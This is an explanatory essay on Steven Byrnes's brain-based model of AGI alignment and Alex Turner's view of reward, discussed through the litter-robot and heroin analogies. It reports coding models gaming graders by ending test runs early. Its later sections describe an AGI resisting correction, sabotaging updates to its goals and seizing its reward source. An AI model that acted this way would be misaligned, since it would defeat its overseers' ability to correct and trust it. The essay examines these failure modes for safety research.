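In an online discussion with Byrnes, one reader questioned how a small, fixed judge could supervise a far more capable learner. Byrnes answered that neither subsystem is a self-contained agent with goals, and elsewhere he compares them to interlocking gears in one machine. The reader agreed, but still saw a loose similarity to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to detect them. Training such a pair makes progress only while the two are fairly evenly matched. In the brain, the Learning Subsystem is about nine times the size of the Steering Subsystem, whose design also has to fit in the genome, so one would expect the cortex to find and exploit the innate circuits' flaws.

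This kind of exploitation can arise without a separate agent inside the system that competes with the grader. The coding models that ended test runs early had no such agent. They did it because reward strengthened whatever behavior passed. Thoughts that get an undeservedly high valence could be strengthened in the same way.

The reader drew a possible answer from Byrnes's work on social drives. The Steering Subsystem could use the learner's abilities through the assessors. An innate circuit can't understand a tax return, but it doesn't have to if a learned assessor predicts whether the thought of one will end in pain or relief. As the person's understanding of the world improves, the assessors have better information to predict from, so a small innate circuit can handle far more than its size suggests.

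The hardwired arbiter remains vulnerable if the assessors that inform it fail. A more detailed understanding of the world also lets the Thought Generator propose plans unlike anything the assessors have learned from. A reader also suggested that evolution may have fixed the worst faults slowly, over millions of years, or may not have finished fixing them. If so, the stability of human drives shows that a small arbiter can work for a learner of human ability after a very long period of testing. An AGI's designers would have much less time, and their learner might be more capable.

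### Concepts that fixed circuits cannot name

Another reader objected that an innate circuit cannot refer to ideas that exist only in a learned model of the world. Sugar is easy to reward because a taste receptor detects it, but no receptor detects human flourishing. Programmers also cannot say in advance which part of an AGI's learned model will represent human flourishing. The reader hoped that mathematical definitions of agency and consciousness would let programmers hardwire concern for other beings. Byrnes liked the idea but did not know how to write the code.

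He proposed a method that he called lousy but believed had some chance of working after much more thought. The AGI would watch videos while people marked the moments that showed human flourishing. Those labels would train an assessor, and the AGI would then receive reward whenever its thoughts activated that assessor strongly.

The reader objected that the assessor might generalize wrongly as the AGI became more intelligent, and that people would have no way to tell. Byrnes agreed, since the labels would fit several concepts equally well, including people who are flourishing and people who look happy on camera. An AGI that pursued the second might get people to smile a lot, whether or not they were flourishing. The fixed part of the system would still work as programmed, because it would only reward a strong signal from the assessor.

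Humans are some evidence that the problem has a solution. Many people care about friends and even strangers, although no gene contains a concept of any particular friend. Innate social circuits become linked to the right learned concepts often enough, and Byrnes regards explaining how this happens as one of the main open problems.

### Reward and goals

Addictive drugs show that even well-tested innate circuits can fail in a new environment. Chen and Macosko compare these drugs and refined sugar to the problem facing caribou, which time their migration by day length. The plants they eat respond to temperature, so as the climate warms, the migration no longer matches the plants' growth. The caribou follow an innate rule that used to work and don't exploit anything, but a drug user's brain also learns to get better at obtaining the drug.

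Many people nevertheless refuse heroin because they foresee addiction. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, explains this by arguing that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it without automatically becoming the learner's goal. His explanation would apply to machines as well.

Suppose people press a button to reward a robot each time it puts litter in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's thoughts about litter and bins. The robot may later work out that it could get reward by pressing the button itself, but this gives it no reason to do so, because its goals concern litter. It can also predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to collect less litter, which makes pressing the button a bad plan by its current goals.

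According to Turner, mathematical proofs that a learner will end up maximizing reward don't refute this, because they typically assume that the learner tries every action often enough to discover what it yields. A person who learned that way would eventually travel across the world to try cocaine, and a robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from his model of the brain. He has never taken cocaine, and the thought of taking it leaves him more or less indifferent, although he knows it would cause intense feelings. His assessors learn strongly from experience and hardly at all from reading, so they judge the plan by what they have learned so far, even if he knows the reward would be large. He thinks an AGI would likewise judge plans with its current assessors, and might want reward for its own sake only if it had a concept of reward and had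 learned to value it.

Turner's view is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the question, and reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern thinks a broad range of learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner limits his main argument to methods that learn actions directly without planning through a model of the world, though he expects much of it to apply more widely. He also concedes that a language model may know about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about how to get reward could then be among the first that training strengthens. The coding models that had read about exploits before their training are consistent with this concern, since they learned to satisfy the grader even when their prompts did not mention hacking.

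### How far the refusal of heroin carries

When a person refuses heroin, learned foresight protects them from a flaw in their innate circuits. This could work in Byrnes's loop as follows, again with invented numbers. Before the first dose, the thought of heroin has a valence of only 1, because the assessors haven't yet learned from the drug's effects. The thought of losing one's job and friends has a valence of −3, which the assessors learned from earlier losses. The plan to take heroin scores the sum, −2, so the person refuses.

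After many doses, the drug's own pull might be 6. The person foresees the same losses, still worth −3, but the plan now scores 3. *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) describes this situation: once addiction is under way, the desire becomes insulated from considerations that would normally weaken it. People may know that they will lose their family if they take the drug, and still take it.

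Foresight therefore protects people best before the first exposure. It can still help afterwards, since people respond to vouchers and other alternatives to the drug, and some seek treatment. Chen and Macosko mention that drugs related to Ozempic have recently had success against addiction. These drugs may work partly by weakening the drives that lead to relapse. Patients who choose such a treatment use what they have learned to change the circuits that mislead them.

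The protection also depends on knowing about the danger in advance. People know heroin is addictive because others became addicted first. The first AGI to encounter an equivalent flaw in its reward function might have no such example, and would have to predict the effect on itself from an understanding of how it works.

A more serious difficulty is that the same foresight could make an AGI resist correction. Suppose the litter robot clears 100 pieces a day but sometimes throws away papers that people need. If it started pressing its own button, it would clear none. If its designers changed its reward so that it left the papers alone, it would clear 80. Both changes are losses by the robot's current goal of clearing litter, so it has a reason to prevent both, even though the second would fix a mistake in that goal.

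Byrnes warns that an AGI with goals for the future would want control of any mechanism that could change those goals, and might sabotage the process that updates its assessors. He doesn't want the assessors to match the reward perfectly either, because then the AGI would value reward itself and try to seize control of its source. So the reward has to keep shaping the AGI's goals until they are good, but stop before the AGI comes to care only about reward.

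Turner suggests keeping the button away from an AI until it can understand what pressing it would do, much as parents keep cocaine away from a child. This helps only if the AI's goals are right by then, because an AI that understands the button can also understand what a correction would do. If its goals are still wrong, its designers may have given it the means to defend them.

Patients who seek treatment for addiction accept a change to their drives because they already want to be rid of the craving. An AGI would accept correction for a similar reason if it cared more about its designers being able to fix its mistakes than about clearing litter. Byrnes lists a drive to do what a human supervisor wants among the things programmers might put in a reward function, but adds that no one knows how to implement it.
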